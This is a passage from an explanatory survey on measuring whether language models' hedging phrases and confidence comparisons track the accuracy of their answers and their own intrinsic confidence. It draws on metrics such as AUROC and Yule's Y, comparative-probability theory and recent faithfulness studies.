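| 48 and 12 | 20 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 48 and 12 | 200 and 200 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 0 | 50 and 49 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Hedging ten times as many answers leaves Y unchanged but lowers AUROC, because most pairs are now ties. Y measures how much hedged and unhedged answers differ in accuracy, while AUROC measures how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones across the whole set. In the last row, the only unhedged answer happens to be right, so b is zero and Y takes its highest possible value, even though a user learns almost nothing from the hedges on the other 99 answers.

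Ulmer and colleagues compared strengtheners, such as "certainly", with weakeners, such as "might", so answers with neither don't count towards Y. When they tested models in different roles, Y ranged from perfect use of the phrases to a negative association. Some models used few such phrases in some roles, so a few answers may have produced some of the extreme values. An evaluator who reports Y should also report the four counts used to calculate it.

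### Phrases that are all too strong

Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, the three measures don't depend on which numbers the evaluator assigns to the phrases, as long as stronger phrases get higher numbers.

| Unhedged read as | Hedged read as | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

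An evaluator who uses only the order avoids arguments about what "probably" means, but she can't tell when all of a speaker's phrases are too strong. Suppose one speaker says "probably" where the model was unhedged and "perhaps" where it hedged, and another says "certainly" and "almost certainly" instead. Both get an AUROC of 0.67, a Y of 1/3 and an area of 0.77, although half of the second speaker's "almost certainly" claims are false.

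She can catch some of these cases by assuming that someone who calls a claim "probably" true thinks it more likely than not, which most people would accept. If only 30% of a speaker's many "probably" claims are true, the speaker is overconfident on any reading that fits this assumption. But the assumption brings back a cutpoint, at 50%, and it can't detect overconfidence in a speaker who says "almost certainly" and is right 60% of the time. Ulmer and colleagues call for notions of calibration in words that don't rely on probabilities. Yule's Y doesn't meet that need, because it measures discrimination.

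### Agreeing on the order

The evaluator still has to rank the phrases. This is easier than assigning numbers, since Petridis and colleagues found that models and people put eleven expressions in the same order on average, even where their percentages differed. The order of some pairs is still unclear, such as "I think" and "probably". Suppose 25 of the 40 hedged answers are marked "probably", and 15 of these are right. The other 15 are marked "I think", and 5 of these are right. The AUROC is 0.69 if "probably" is the stronger phrase, 0.67 if the two are equal and 0.64 if "I think" is stronger. An evaluator who isn't sure of the order can report the range from 0.64 to 0.69.

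The evaluator shouldn't rank the phrases by how often the model was right when using them. Suppose a model is right on half of its 60 unhedged answers and on 80% of its 40 hedged ones. If unhedged answers are ranked as more confident, the AUROC is 0.35, which correctly indicates that the model's wording misleads people. If the evaluator instead ranks hedged answers higher because they were right more often, the AUROC rises to 0.65 and no longer shows the problem.

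The order may also not hold across subjects, as Keynes's view of incomparable probabilities suggests. Even if it does, pooling subjects can make a model's hedging look more informative than it is within each subject. Suppose the 60 unhedged answers in the original table are all about geography and the 40 hedged ones are all about physics. The AUROC is still 0.67, but only because the model hedges on its weaker subject. Within each subject, its wording doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator can check for this by calculating AUROC separately for each subject.

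### Asking which answer a model is surer of

A speaker who uses only a few confidence phrases will give many answers the same level of confidence. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, get a finer order by asking for comparisons. They show a model two questions with its own answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The model names one, so it expresses its confidence entirely in words. They expected comparing two questions to be easier for a model than choosing between, say, 85% and 90%. In earlier work, they had found that GPT-4 gave half of its answers across 12 datasets the same confidence score, 0.9.

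They pair each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random. Each comparison involves two questions, so a question takes part in about 30 comparisons on average. To turn the results into scores, they treat the questions as players in a tournament and each comparison as a match.

One of their methods is Elo rating, best known from chess. Every question starts with a score of 1,000. Before each match, the method calculates the probability that the eventual winner, with score w, would beat the loser, with score l:

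P = 1 / (1 + 10^((l − w)/K))

The winner's score then rises by K(1 − P) points and the loser's falls by the same amount, so a surprising result changes the scores more than an expected one. Shrivastava and colleagues usually set K to 400. When two new questions are compared, P is 0.5, so their scores become 1,200 and 800.

Another method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits all the scores at once. It assumes that question i beats question j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j), and finds the scores that make the observed results most likely, with a small penalty for extreme scores. Without the penalty, a question that beats another in three matches out of four should get a score three times as high. A third method, TrueSkill, also tracks how uncertain each score is. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores from every method so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

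The paper tests five models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions in science, social science and common sense. It compares the method with asking directly for a score from 0 to 1, and with self-consistency, which asks 15 times and combines the answers and scores. In the table, "area" is the area under the selective accuracy curve, and the figures for comparisons come from whichever of the three ranking methods did best.

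| Model | Area, direct | Area, self-consistency | Area, comparisons | AUROC, direct | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
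| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

On average, comparisons raised the area by 3.5 percentage points over direct scores and by 1.7 points over self-consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with self-consistency ahead by 0.1 points. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute its small gains to its ability to judge its confidence well when asked directly.

The advantage over direct scores is convincing, since it appears for every model on both measures. The advantage over self-consistency is much weaker. More than half of it comes from Llama, without which the average gain falls to 0.9 points. On AUROC, comparisons beat self-consistency for only two of the five models. The two measures may disagree because self-consistency can change the model's answers, and the area depends on whether those answers are right as well as on how well confidence is placed.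 For Llama and GPT-4o, comparisons did best on most of the science questions, while self-consistency did better on most of the common-sense ones.

Making more comparisons increased Llama's lead over self-consistency from 2.2 points with five calls per question to 4.9 with fifteen, but GPT-4o's lead stopped growing at ten calls. Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice lowered its area under the curve slightly, from 0.872 to 0.868, and sometimes led it to invent evidence that made it confident in both answers.

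When the researchers hid GPT-4o's answers and asked it only which question was harder, its area fell to 0.819, compared with 0.840 for direct scores. The model could therefore judge difficulty fairly well from the questions alone, but some of its confidence depended on the answer it had given.

### When an order fits some probabilities

Some of the models' confidence comparisons were circular. For example, a model might rank its confidence in answer A above B, B above C, and C above A. This would be impossible if each comparison reflected which credence was higher. The ranking methods still turn circular comparisons into scores, and nobody could detect the conflict from the scores alone. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has credences at all should therefore look at the comparisons.

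Philosophers have studied what else an order must satisfy if it is to fit a probability function, an assignment of numbers that obeys the laws of probability. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, sets out five axioms that de Finetti proposed:

1. A claim that must be true is more probable than one that can't be.
2. No claim is less probable than one that can't be true.
3. If X is at least as probable as Y, and Y is at least as probable as Z, then X is at least as probable as Z.
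4. Of any two claims, at least one is at least as probable as the other.
5. If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, then X is at least as probable as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as probable as "Y or Z".

Konek illustrates the last axiom with a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors, A, B or C. Someone who is more confident that the car is behind A than behind B must also be more confident in "A or C" than in "B or C", because adding the same door to both options shouldn't change their order.

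Keynes would reject the fourth axiom, and Konek gives an example that supports him. Konek has no opinion about whether copper is more likely to cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than nickel is to cost over £3. He is not more confident in one than the other, and he is not equally confident in both. *The Case for Comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2023) defends a similar principle to the axiom, arguing that all comparative expressions in ordinary language obey it. If this is right, one of the two outcomes must be at least as probable as the other, but it wouldn't follow that Konek has a view about which.

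In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved de Finetti's conjecture that any order that obeys his axioms fits some probability function. In a version of their counterexample, five runners are in a race that exactly one of them will win. A spectator gives Ann a weight of 39, Bob 9, Cat 20, Dan 29 and Eve 60. She ranks groups of runners by their total weight, except that she puts "Ann, Bob or Dan" (77) above "Cat or Eve" (80).

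The exception doesn't break any of the axioms. No other group has a total between 77 and 80, so swapping these two groups doesn't change the rest of the order. The two groups also share no runners and together include every runner, so the fifth axiom doesn't connect this comparison with any other. But we also need to look at four of her comparisons together.

| She is more confident that the winner is | than that the winner is |
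|---|---|
| Ann (39) | Bob or Dan (38) |
| Cat or Dan (49) | Ann or Bob (48) |
| Bob or Eve (69) | Ann or Dan (68) |
| Ann, Bob or Dan (77) | Cat or Eve (80) |

Ann, Bob and Dan each appear twice in each column, and Cat and Eve each appear once, so the two columns must add up to the same total whatever probabilities the runners have. But if the probabilities fitted her order, every group on the left would be more probable than the group beside it, and the left column would have the higher total. So no probability function fits her order.

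In 1964 the logician Dana Scott found a condition that rules out all cases of this kind. It concerns two equally long lists of claims that are certain to contain the same number of true claims. If every claim on the first list is at least as probable as its partner on the second, then none may be strictly more probable than its partner. When there are finitely many possibilities, any order that meets this condition and the first, second and fourth axioms fits at least one probability function.

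One argument for obeying Scott's condition is that someone who breaks it can lose money. Suppose the spectator holds four tickets, one for each group in the right-hand column, and each pays £1 if the winner is in its group. She prefers the tickets in the left-hand column, so she pays a penny for each swap. Her new tickets pay the same as the old ones whoever wins, so she has lost four pence. Thomas Icard developed a similar argument in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2016), proving that a person is systematically open to such losses if and only if no probability function fits her comparisons.

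The argument assumes that she will pay to swap a less probable ticket for a more probable one, and that she treats each swap separately. She could keep her order of confidence and refuse the fourth swap once she saw where the sequence was leading. Someone with opinions but no preferences, like Eriksson and Hájek's monk, wouldn't trade at all. The argument also applies poorly to a language model that names the answer it is more confident in but has no stake in any bet.

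Conditions like Scott's don't matter for most evaluations. If the claims are logically unrelated, like the answers to separate trivia questions, any order without circles fits some probabilities, because the evaluator can assign lower numbers further down the list. The further conditions apply only when a model also compares combinations, such as "Ann or Bob". Testing those comparisons would show much more about whether the model's confidence behaves like probability.

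A further test could check how comparisons of confidence change with new evidence. In *Comparative Learning*, Eva (2023) defends a rule for revising these comparisons without numbers. After learning a fact, someone should be more confident in X than in Y if she was already more confident in "X and the fact" than in "Y and the fact". Someone who updates numerical credences by the usual rule of probability theory would do the same.

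### Scoring the order for accuracy

Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy based their argument on accuracy instead of money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they score every pair of claims a person ranks. If one claim is true and the other false, the person gets 1 point for ranking the true one higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for ranking the false one higher. If both are true or both are false, any ranking gets 1 point. AUROC uses the same scoring for pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so their argument helps explain why a tie should count as half a point.

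Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident of rain in Leeds and 60% confident of rain in Naples, and treats the two as independent. She therefore expects rain only in Leeds with 28% probability and only in Naples with 18% probability. Ranking Leeds higher has an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for a tie and 0.72 for ranking Naples higher. Whenever her two credences differ, the honest order has the highest expected score. If a tie earned 0.6 points instead of 0.5 when only one claim was true, she would sometimes do better by calling two claims equal when she was slightly more confident in one. If it earned only 0.4, she would never gain by reporting equal confidence.

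This score is not strictly proper when the two credences are equal, although the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it that. In that case, a tie and either ranking have the same expected score, so honestly reporting a tie does no better than reporting either ranking. Raidl and Spohn (2020) are more careful in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, requiring only that no other judgment do better than the honest one.

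Fitelson and McCarthy add up the scores for all pairs of claims. They propose that a rational person should avoid a dominated order, which is one for which some other order scores at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. For example, someone might be equally confident that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932 and that it opened in 1932. If it opened in another month of that year, she gets half a point for this pair. Ranking the less specific claim higher would earn 1 point in every case, because the bridge can't have opened in March 1932 without opening in 1932.

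They proved that if an order fits a probability function that gives every possibility some chance, no other order dominates it. This doesn't show that a rational person's order must fit such a function, because other orders can also be undominated. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or blue" than on "black or blue". The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961. If we treat these preferences as an order of confidence, they break de Finetti's fifth axiom.

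Suppose someone thinks this way and is equally uncertain about red and blue. Whichever colour comes up, she loses 3 points on her comparisons, as does someone who treats all three colours alike. An order that dominated hers would lose fewer than 3 points on average across the colours. No such order exists, because treating the colours alike gives the lowest possible average when each has a credence of 1/3. Avoiding dominance therefore doesn't require probabilities. Fitelson and McCarthy showed that undominated orders fit a Dempster–Shafer belief function, a looser model that can assign support to "red or blue" without dividing it between the two colours.

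Raidl and Spohn object that the score already favours probability, because Fitelson and McCarthy chose its credits to reward someone with probabilistic credences. Norton makes a similar charge of circularity against the Brier score. Raidl and Spohn construct another score, which rewards right comparisons as well as penalising wrong ones, and gives one of these aims priority over the other. The orders that do best on it are exactly those of ranking theory, which Spohn developed as an alternative to probability.

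In ranking theory, a person believes a combination of claims only as firmly as the claim they believe least. In probability theory, ten independent claims that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all being true. The difference would matter for a long answer that marks each of ten statements "very likely". Raidl and Spohn conclude that accuracy alone can't decide between the two theories, since each does well by its own plausible standard, and they don't claim that their score is better than Fitelson and McCarthy's. The choice has to rest partly on other grounds, such as whether it is acceptable to be sure of each statement in a book while doubting that all of them are true.

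### Why a fitted score is not a probability

Sometimes an order is detailed enough to determine exact numbers. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a philosophical manuscript, gives an example with four possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. Suppose someone is as confident in the first as in the other three together, and equally confident in each of those three. The first must have a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If she is instead as confident in the first as in any two of the others together, the first must have a probability of 2/5 and the others 1/5 each.

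In both cases she can compare equal parts, much as people measure a table by laying identical rods along it. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti worked out in 1976 when this is possible in general. But if there are only two possibilities, and she is more confident in rain than in no rain, any probability of rain above 1/2 and below 1 fits her order of confidence.

The manuscript argues that a person's preferences can sometimes reveal the missing numbers. If someone is indifferent between winning £30 if it rains and winning £70 if it doesn't, and values each pound equally, her credence in rain must be 70%. More broadly, the manuscript claims that the order of confidence alone doesn't always explain why it makes sense to say that someone is twice as confident in one thing as in another.

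The comparisons that Shrivastava and colleagues collected involve no equal parts and no bets, so they cannot determine any probabilities. A model that is 99%, 98% and 97% sure of three answers could make the same choices between them as one that is 30%, 20% and 10% sure. Rescaling would give the top answer 1 and the bottom answer 0 in both cases. Adding easier questions to the pool could also lower an answer's score without changing the chance that it is right.

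The probabilities in the Elo and Bradley–Terry formulas are the chances that the model will choose one question over another, not that its answer is right. They also depend on the settings. With K at 400, two new questions have scores of 1,200 and 800 after one match, which imply a 91% chance that the same question would win again. If the winner gained only 16 points, as is common in chess, the formula would imply 55%. A question that wins every match would have an infinite Bradley–Terry score without the penalty for extreme scores, so its score depends largely on how strong a penalty the researcher chose.

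An evaluator who wants probabilities can fit a correction to a set of questions with known answers, as Wang and colleagues did with Platt scaling. She could also add claims with known probabilities to the comparisons, such as drawing a black ball from an urn with 70 black balls out of 100. If the model is surer of its answer than of that draw, but less sure than of a draw from an urn with 80 black balls out of 100, its credence should lie between 70% and 80%. This works only if the model compares facts with draws consistently, which the evaluator can check by repeating the question with other urns and looking for contradictions.

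## Whether the phrase matches the model's own confidence

Codebooks, distributions, payoff tables and rankings all compare a model's phrases with the truth of its answers. An evaluator can instead compare the phrases with the model's own confidence. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for the Sydney Harbour Bridge from its training text. Every time anyone asks, it answers "1930" in wording that expresses certainty. The answer is wrong, but the wording matches the model's confidence. Researchers call this match faithfulness. They compare the wording with intrinsic confidence, an estimate of how sure the model is, based on its behaviour or internal workings rather than its own statements about its confidence.

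A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. For example, a model that marks 100 answers "probably" and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated if we read the word as 70%. But if we measure its confidence by how often it repeats an answer when asked again, that confidence might be 100% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. "Probably" would then understate its confidence by 30 points on the first half and overstate it by 30 points on the second.

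Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give two reasons to aim for faithfulness rather than calibration. The first is that calibration requires a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that can't do this would have to hedge everything equally, which would make the hedges useless, but it can in principle always access its own uncertainty. The second reason is honesty. They imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums and is very confident of them. To be calibrated, it would have to write "I think so, but I'm really not sure" about claims it did not doubt.

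Honesty is the better argument for matching the phrase to the model's own confidence, because the match helps a person who acts on an answer only if that confidence is some guide to whether the answer is right. When that confidence is misleading, faithful wording would at least show an evaluator that the fault lay in what the model had learned and not in how it chose its phrases.

### Estimating confidence from repeated answers

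To estimate intrinsic confidence in a claim, Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question 20 more times and have a second language model check each new answer against the claim. The estimate is

conf(A) = 1 − c / k

where A is the claim, k is the number of new answers and c is the number that contradict it. If 6 of the 20 give a year other than 1932, the model's confidence in 1932 is 0.7.

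Counting contradictions is less strict than requiring answers to mean the same thing. A model might say half the time that Barack Obama was born in "Hawaii" and half the time that he was born in "Honolulu, Hawaii". An earlier method groups answers only if each implies the other, so it would treat these as different answers and make the model look unsure, although they don't contradict each other.

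Refusals are harder to handle. Yona and colleagues told the checking model to record no contradiction when an answer avoids the question. A model that said 1932 ten times and declined ten times would therefore have a confidence of 1. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts unclear cases as half a contradiction. If the checker puts refusals in that class, the same model would have a confidence of 0.75.

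Yona and colleagues measure wording by its decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based only on the response. A language model estimates this probability. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over all its claims. When the model's confidence is 0.7, "Probably 1932" scores 1 if "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, and a plain "1932" scores 0.7 because its decisiveness is 1.

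The method still depends on translating phrases into numbers, and the translation can be poor. Liu and colleagues found that scores from the original setup had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's average ratings of the same hedges, compared with 0.67 for their own setup. This weakness affects the scores of models that hedge, but not findings about models that never do.

### What hedging everything equally would score

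A simple average of these scores would favour confident models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence and give each bin equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

They say that choosing the level of decisiveness at random also gives 0.5, but this is true only if the choice is always between the two extremes. When confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that uses the same decisiveness d for every answer scores

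1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2.

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Highly likely" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Wording unrelated to the model's confidence can thus score as high as 0.75. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 is better than a model would get by never hedging, but it isn't evidence that the model hedges when its confidence is low.

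Yona and colleagues tested five models from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families, all since replaced, on two sets of factual questions. Natural Questions contains queries from real users, and PopQA covers people and works, many of them obscure. With a plain prompt, the models never hedged, and their scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompting the models to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, which is about what it would have scored by writing "probably" every time.

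Decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt. The models hedged some answers that they would have repeated consistently, and firmly stated others that they would often have changed.

### Prompting for self-awareness

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten question sets covering subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense. When the models were not told to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Using the best of several simple prompts for each model and question set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the instruction mattered little. Twelve strategies that were more elaborate, such as worked examples, personas and promised rewards, improved a model's average by at most 0.08.

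Their own method, MetaFaith, draws on research into metacognition, people's awareness of their own thinking. A strong language model writes instructions that describe the answering model as having great insight into its own confidence. The instructions can also include examples of hedges. Developers can put them in front of any question without retraining the model. The table gives average scores on PopQA for instructions that GPT-4o wrote.

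| Model | Simple instruction to hedge | With examples of hedges | With description of self-awareness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For three of the four models, the examples of hedges produced well over half of the gain without the description of self-awareness, which Liu and colleagues call crucial. None of the scores is above 0.75, so the models could have reached them by hedging more on every question. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to know whether decisiveness rose and fell with confidence under the new instructions.

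In a separate test, people preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time. The instructions also had little effect on accuracy. These are good reasons to use the method, but people preferring an answer doesn't show that its hedges match the model's confidence.

Liu and colleagues also report that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can reduce faithfulness. Two such methods lowered faithfulness scores from above 0.5 to between 0.10 and 0.29, far below what a model that never hedges would normally score. One of them, SAR, estimates uncertainty from the probabilities of a model's words and doesn't itself rewrite the answer, so at least part of the drop it caused may come from a change in the confidence estimate rather than from worse hedging.

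### Looking for a private vocabulary

All these scores are based on how people interpret the phrases. A model might use "perhaps" only for claims it is quite sure of. It would score badly, but anyone who learned this habit could still tell how confident it was. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, two of the MetaFaith researchers, Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan, examined whether models use such phrases consistently, even if not as people do.

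They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and told them to hedge, using at most one hedging phrase per sentence. For each phrase, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model used it, separately for each set. They included phrases that appeared at least ten times, and counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. These averages come from the models' own use of each phrase, not from human interpretations of it or from the percentages that models give when asked what it means.

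If a model used phrases consistently, its average confidence when it said "probably" on one set of questions would predict its confidence when it said "probably" on another. For GPT-5, these predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. The averages for Qwen3-32B show how much the meaning of a phrase can shift.

| Qwen3-32B, average confidence | SimpleQA | PopQA | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
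|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The phrase this model uses gives little indication of its confidence in a particular answer. Its confidence is higher when it uses "possibly" about school science than when it uses "probably" about an obscure film. Within a single question set, the phrases are close together. On PopQA, "probably" and "possibly" are only 16 points apart, while the confidence of individual "probably" answers has a standard deviation of 18 points.

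Liu and Cohan measure the separation between phrases by dividing the standard deviation of the phrases' averages by the mean of those averages. Averaged over the question sets, this ratio ranges from 0.08 to 0.29 across the models. At 0.08, phrases with a mean of 90% would have a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points.

The order of the phrases looked much more stable at first. The next table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of question sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column leaves out unhedged answers.

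| Model | Error, same set | Error, other sets | Separation of phrases | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
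| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For Qwen3-32B, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27, so most of the apparent stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, and Qwen3-1.7B's correlation rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors but also some of the least distinct phrases, which suggests that a small error is weak evidence that a model uses different phrases for different levels of confidence. If a model's confidence is nearly always about 0.9, predicting 0.9 works well whichever phrase it uses. A fairer test would measure how much knowing the phrase improves on predicting the model's average confidence for every question.

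Liu and Cohan conclude that models do not apply even their own vocabulary consistently. The results support this if each phrase is supposed to have a fixed meaning, but not if its meaning can vary by subject. For many of the models, the confidence behind a phrase was higher on question sets where the model was more accurate. A phrase could therefore mean something like "less sure than usual for this subject", which would be somewhat useful to a reader who knew how well the model did on that subject. People's use of such phrases also varies with context. But most users don't know a model's usual confidence on a subject, and the weak rank correlations suggest that even the ranking of hedges by confidence often changes.

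The researchers also tried a self-awareness prompt based on MetaFaith with four of the models. It reduced the separation between phrases for all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. We might expect this if the prompt mainly makes models hedge more, without improving their choice of hedges.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the way Liu and Cohan identified hedges. In one of their examples, GPT-5 writes that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae. Their method counts "often" as a hedge, although the word is part of the claim and describes how frequently something happens. Liu and Cohan also ran the models with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

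### What agreement between answers measures

Comparing a phrase with the model's intrinsic confidence requires an estimate of that confidence, and twenty answers give only a rough one. If a model would agree with a claim 70% of the time in the long run, a sample of 20 answers will usually show agreement between 50% and 90%, with an average error of about 8 points. Even perfectly chosen phrases would therefore get a faithfulness score below 1.

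The estimate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two one-word answers. At a temperature T, it chooses them in proportion to 0.6^(1/T) and 0.4^(1/T). It gives the first answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, and almost always near zero. Its measured confidence changes even though what it has learned does not. Liu and Cohan used a temperature of 1 for most models and the developer's recommended settings for the Qwen3 family, so two models with the same estimate may not be equally confident.

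Liu and colleagues report that they used beam search to get the extra answers in the *MetaFaith* experiments. Beam search looks for the most probable sequences of words instead of drawing answers at random, so an answer that a model would give once in a thousand attempts can count as much as one it would give nine times in ten. This could make a confident model appear unsure.

The researchers also tried other estimates of confidence but left them out of the main experiments because they matched the models' wording poorly. In a test of whether wording matches confidence, choosing the estimate that matches best makes the models look more faithful than they might otherwise. The poor match also suggests that the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

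A model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has different answers for the premiere and the general release, and a model that has learned both dates may give either. To avoid this, Yona and colleagues used only questions that should have one right answer. Users' questions are often less precise, so disagreement between answers is a less reliable sign of low confidence in ordinary use.

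The most serious problem is that a model can repeat an error consistently. The model that always gives 1930 for the bridge has an intrinsic confidence of 1, so the method scores "certainly 1930" as perfectly faithful. That score is right if the evaluator cares only about faithfulness and repetition shows confidence. But the model may repeat 1930 only because the mistake is common in its training text. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's knowledge. The same may be true of repeated answers, because the model learned those from text too.

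### Whether a model has credences at all

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they say that a model is 70% confident, and whether such statements are ever true. They discuss three ways of measuring a model's credence, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

- Ask the model how confident it is, and take the percentage it states.
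- Ask who directed the film 100 times. If the model names Fincher in 95 answers, its credence is about 95%.
- Ask whether the claim is true or false, and take the probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean such statements literally, since the statements appear to describe a model's degree of confidence and researchers support them with measurements, as if there were a fact to discover. They reject two other readings. The first is that the statements are shorthand for the probabilities a model assigns to its next word, which they reject because researchers also attribute confidence about films, arithmetic and much else.

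The statements might instead describe useful numbers that researchers can extract from a model, whether or not it has any confidence. That would be enough for engineers who want a warning signal. Keeling and Street reply that many of the researchers say they want models to be honest about their own internal states. Lin and colleagues, for example, pointed out that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, which they regarded as a kind of dishonesty. That worry makes sense only if the model has its own confidence to misreport.

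This is a good account of what the researchers mean, but Keeling and Street accept that it doesn't show the researchers are right. They think models plausibly have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, statements about those credences may be generally false, because the available methods may not track them.

The later results give some support to this last doubt. Good methods of estimating a model's confidence should give similar results, but different estimates can diverge. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, the numbers GPT-5 gave when asked for its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than its hedges did. The estimates that Liu and colleagues set aside also matched the wording much less closely than agreement between answers did. Such divergence doesn't prove that models lack credences, since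 one method could be accurate and the others poor, but an evaluator needs a reason to trust the method she chooses.

What counts as a reason depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street say that credences are usually viewed as real mental states that, together with preferences, cause behaviour. On this view, agreement between answers is too narrow a test, because it covers only what a model says when asked the same question again. A credence should also affect other choices, such as whether to decline a question when mistakes have serious consequences. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* did not use their stated confidence in this way. That counts against treating their stated numbers as credences, though they might have had other credences that they did not report.

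If we instead construct a model's credences from its preferences, we don't need to find them inside the model, but its choices must be sufficiently consistent. Circular comparisons like those Shrivastava and colleagues found make credences harder to construct, and so do answers that change with the wording of the prompt.

Because a language model learns to predict text, a 75% probability for the word "True" may be an estimate of how often people would write "True" at that point. For a common misconception, this probability could be high even if the model also had information that counted against the claim. Similarly, the model in Yona and colleagues' example that absorbed conspiracy theories may believe them, or it may only predict what people on the forums would write. It could give the same answer 20 times out of 20 in either case.

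An evaluator can use the faithfulness score without deciding whether a model has a credence, by treating the score as a comparison between the model's wording and the stability of its answers. If a model's answer is "certainly 1932" but it would give another year in 6 of 20 attempts, the person who asked has good reason to want to know that.

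## Judging a phrase by what readers do with it

An evaluator can also measure how the model's wording affects a reader's beliefs. For example, she can show someone the answer "Probably 1932", ask how likely he now thinks it is that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened that year, and score his reply as a forecast. She doesn't need a codebook, because the reader turns the phrase into a number himself, and she doesn't need to know whether the model has a credence.

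### Calibration relative to a reader

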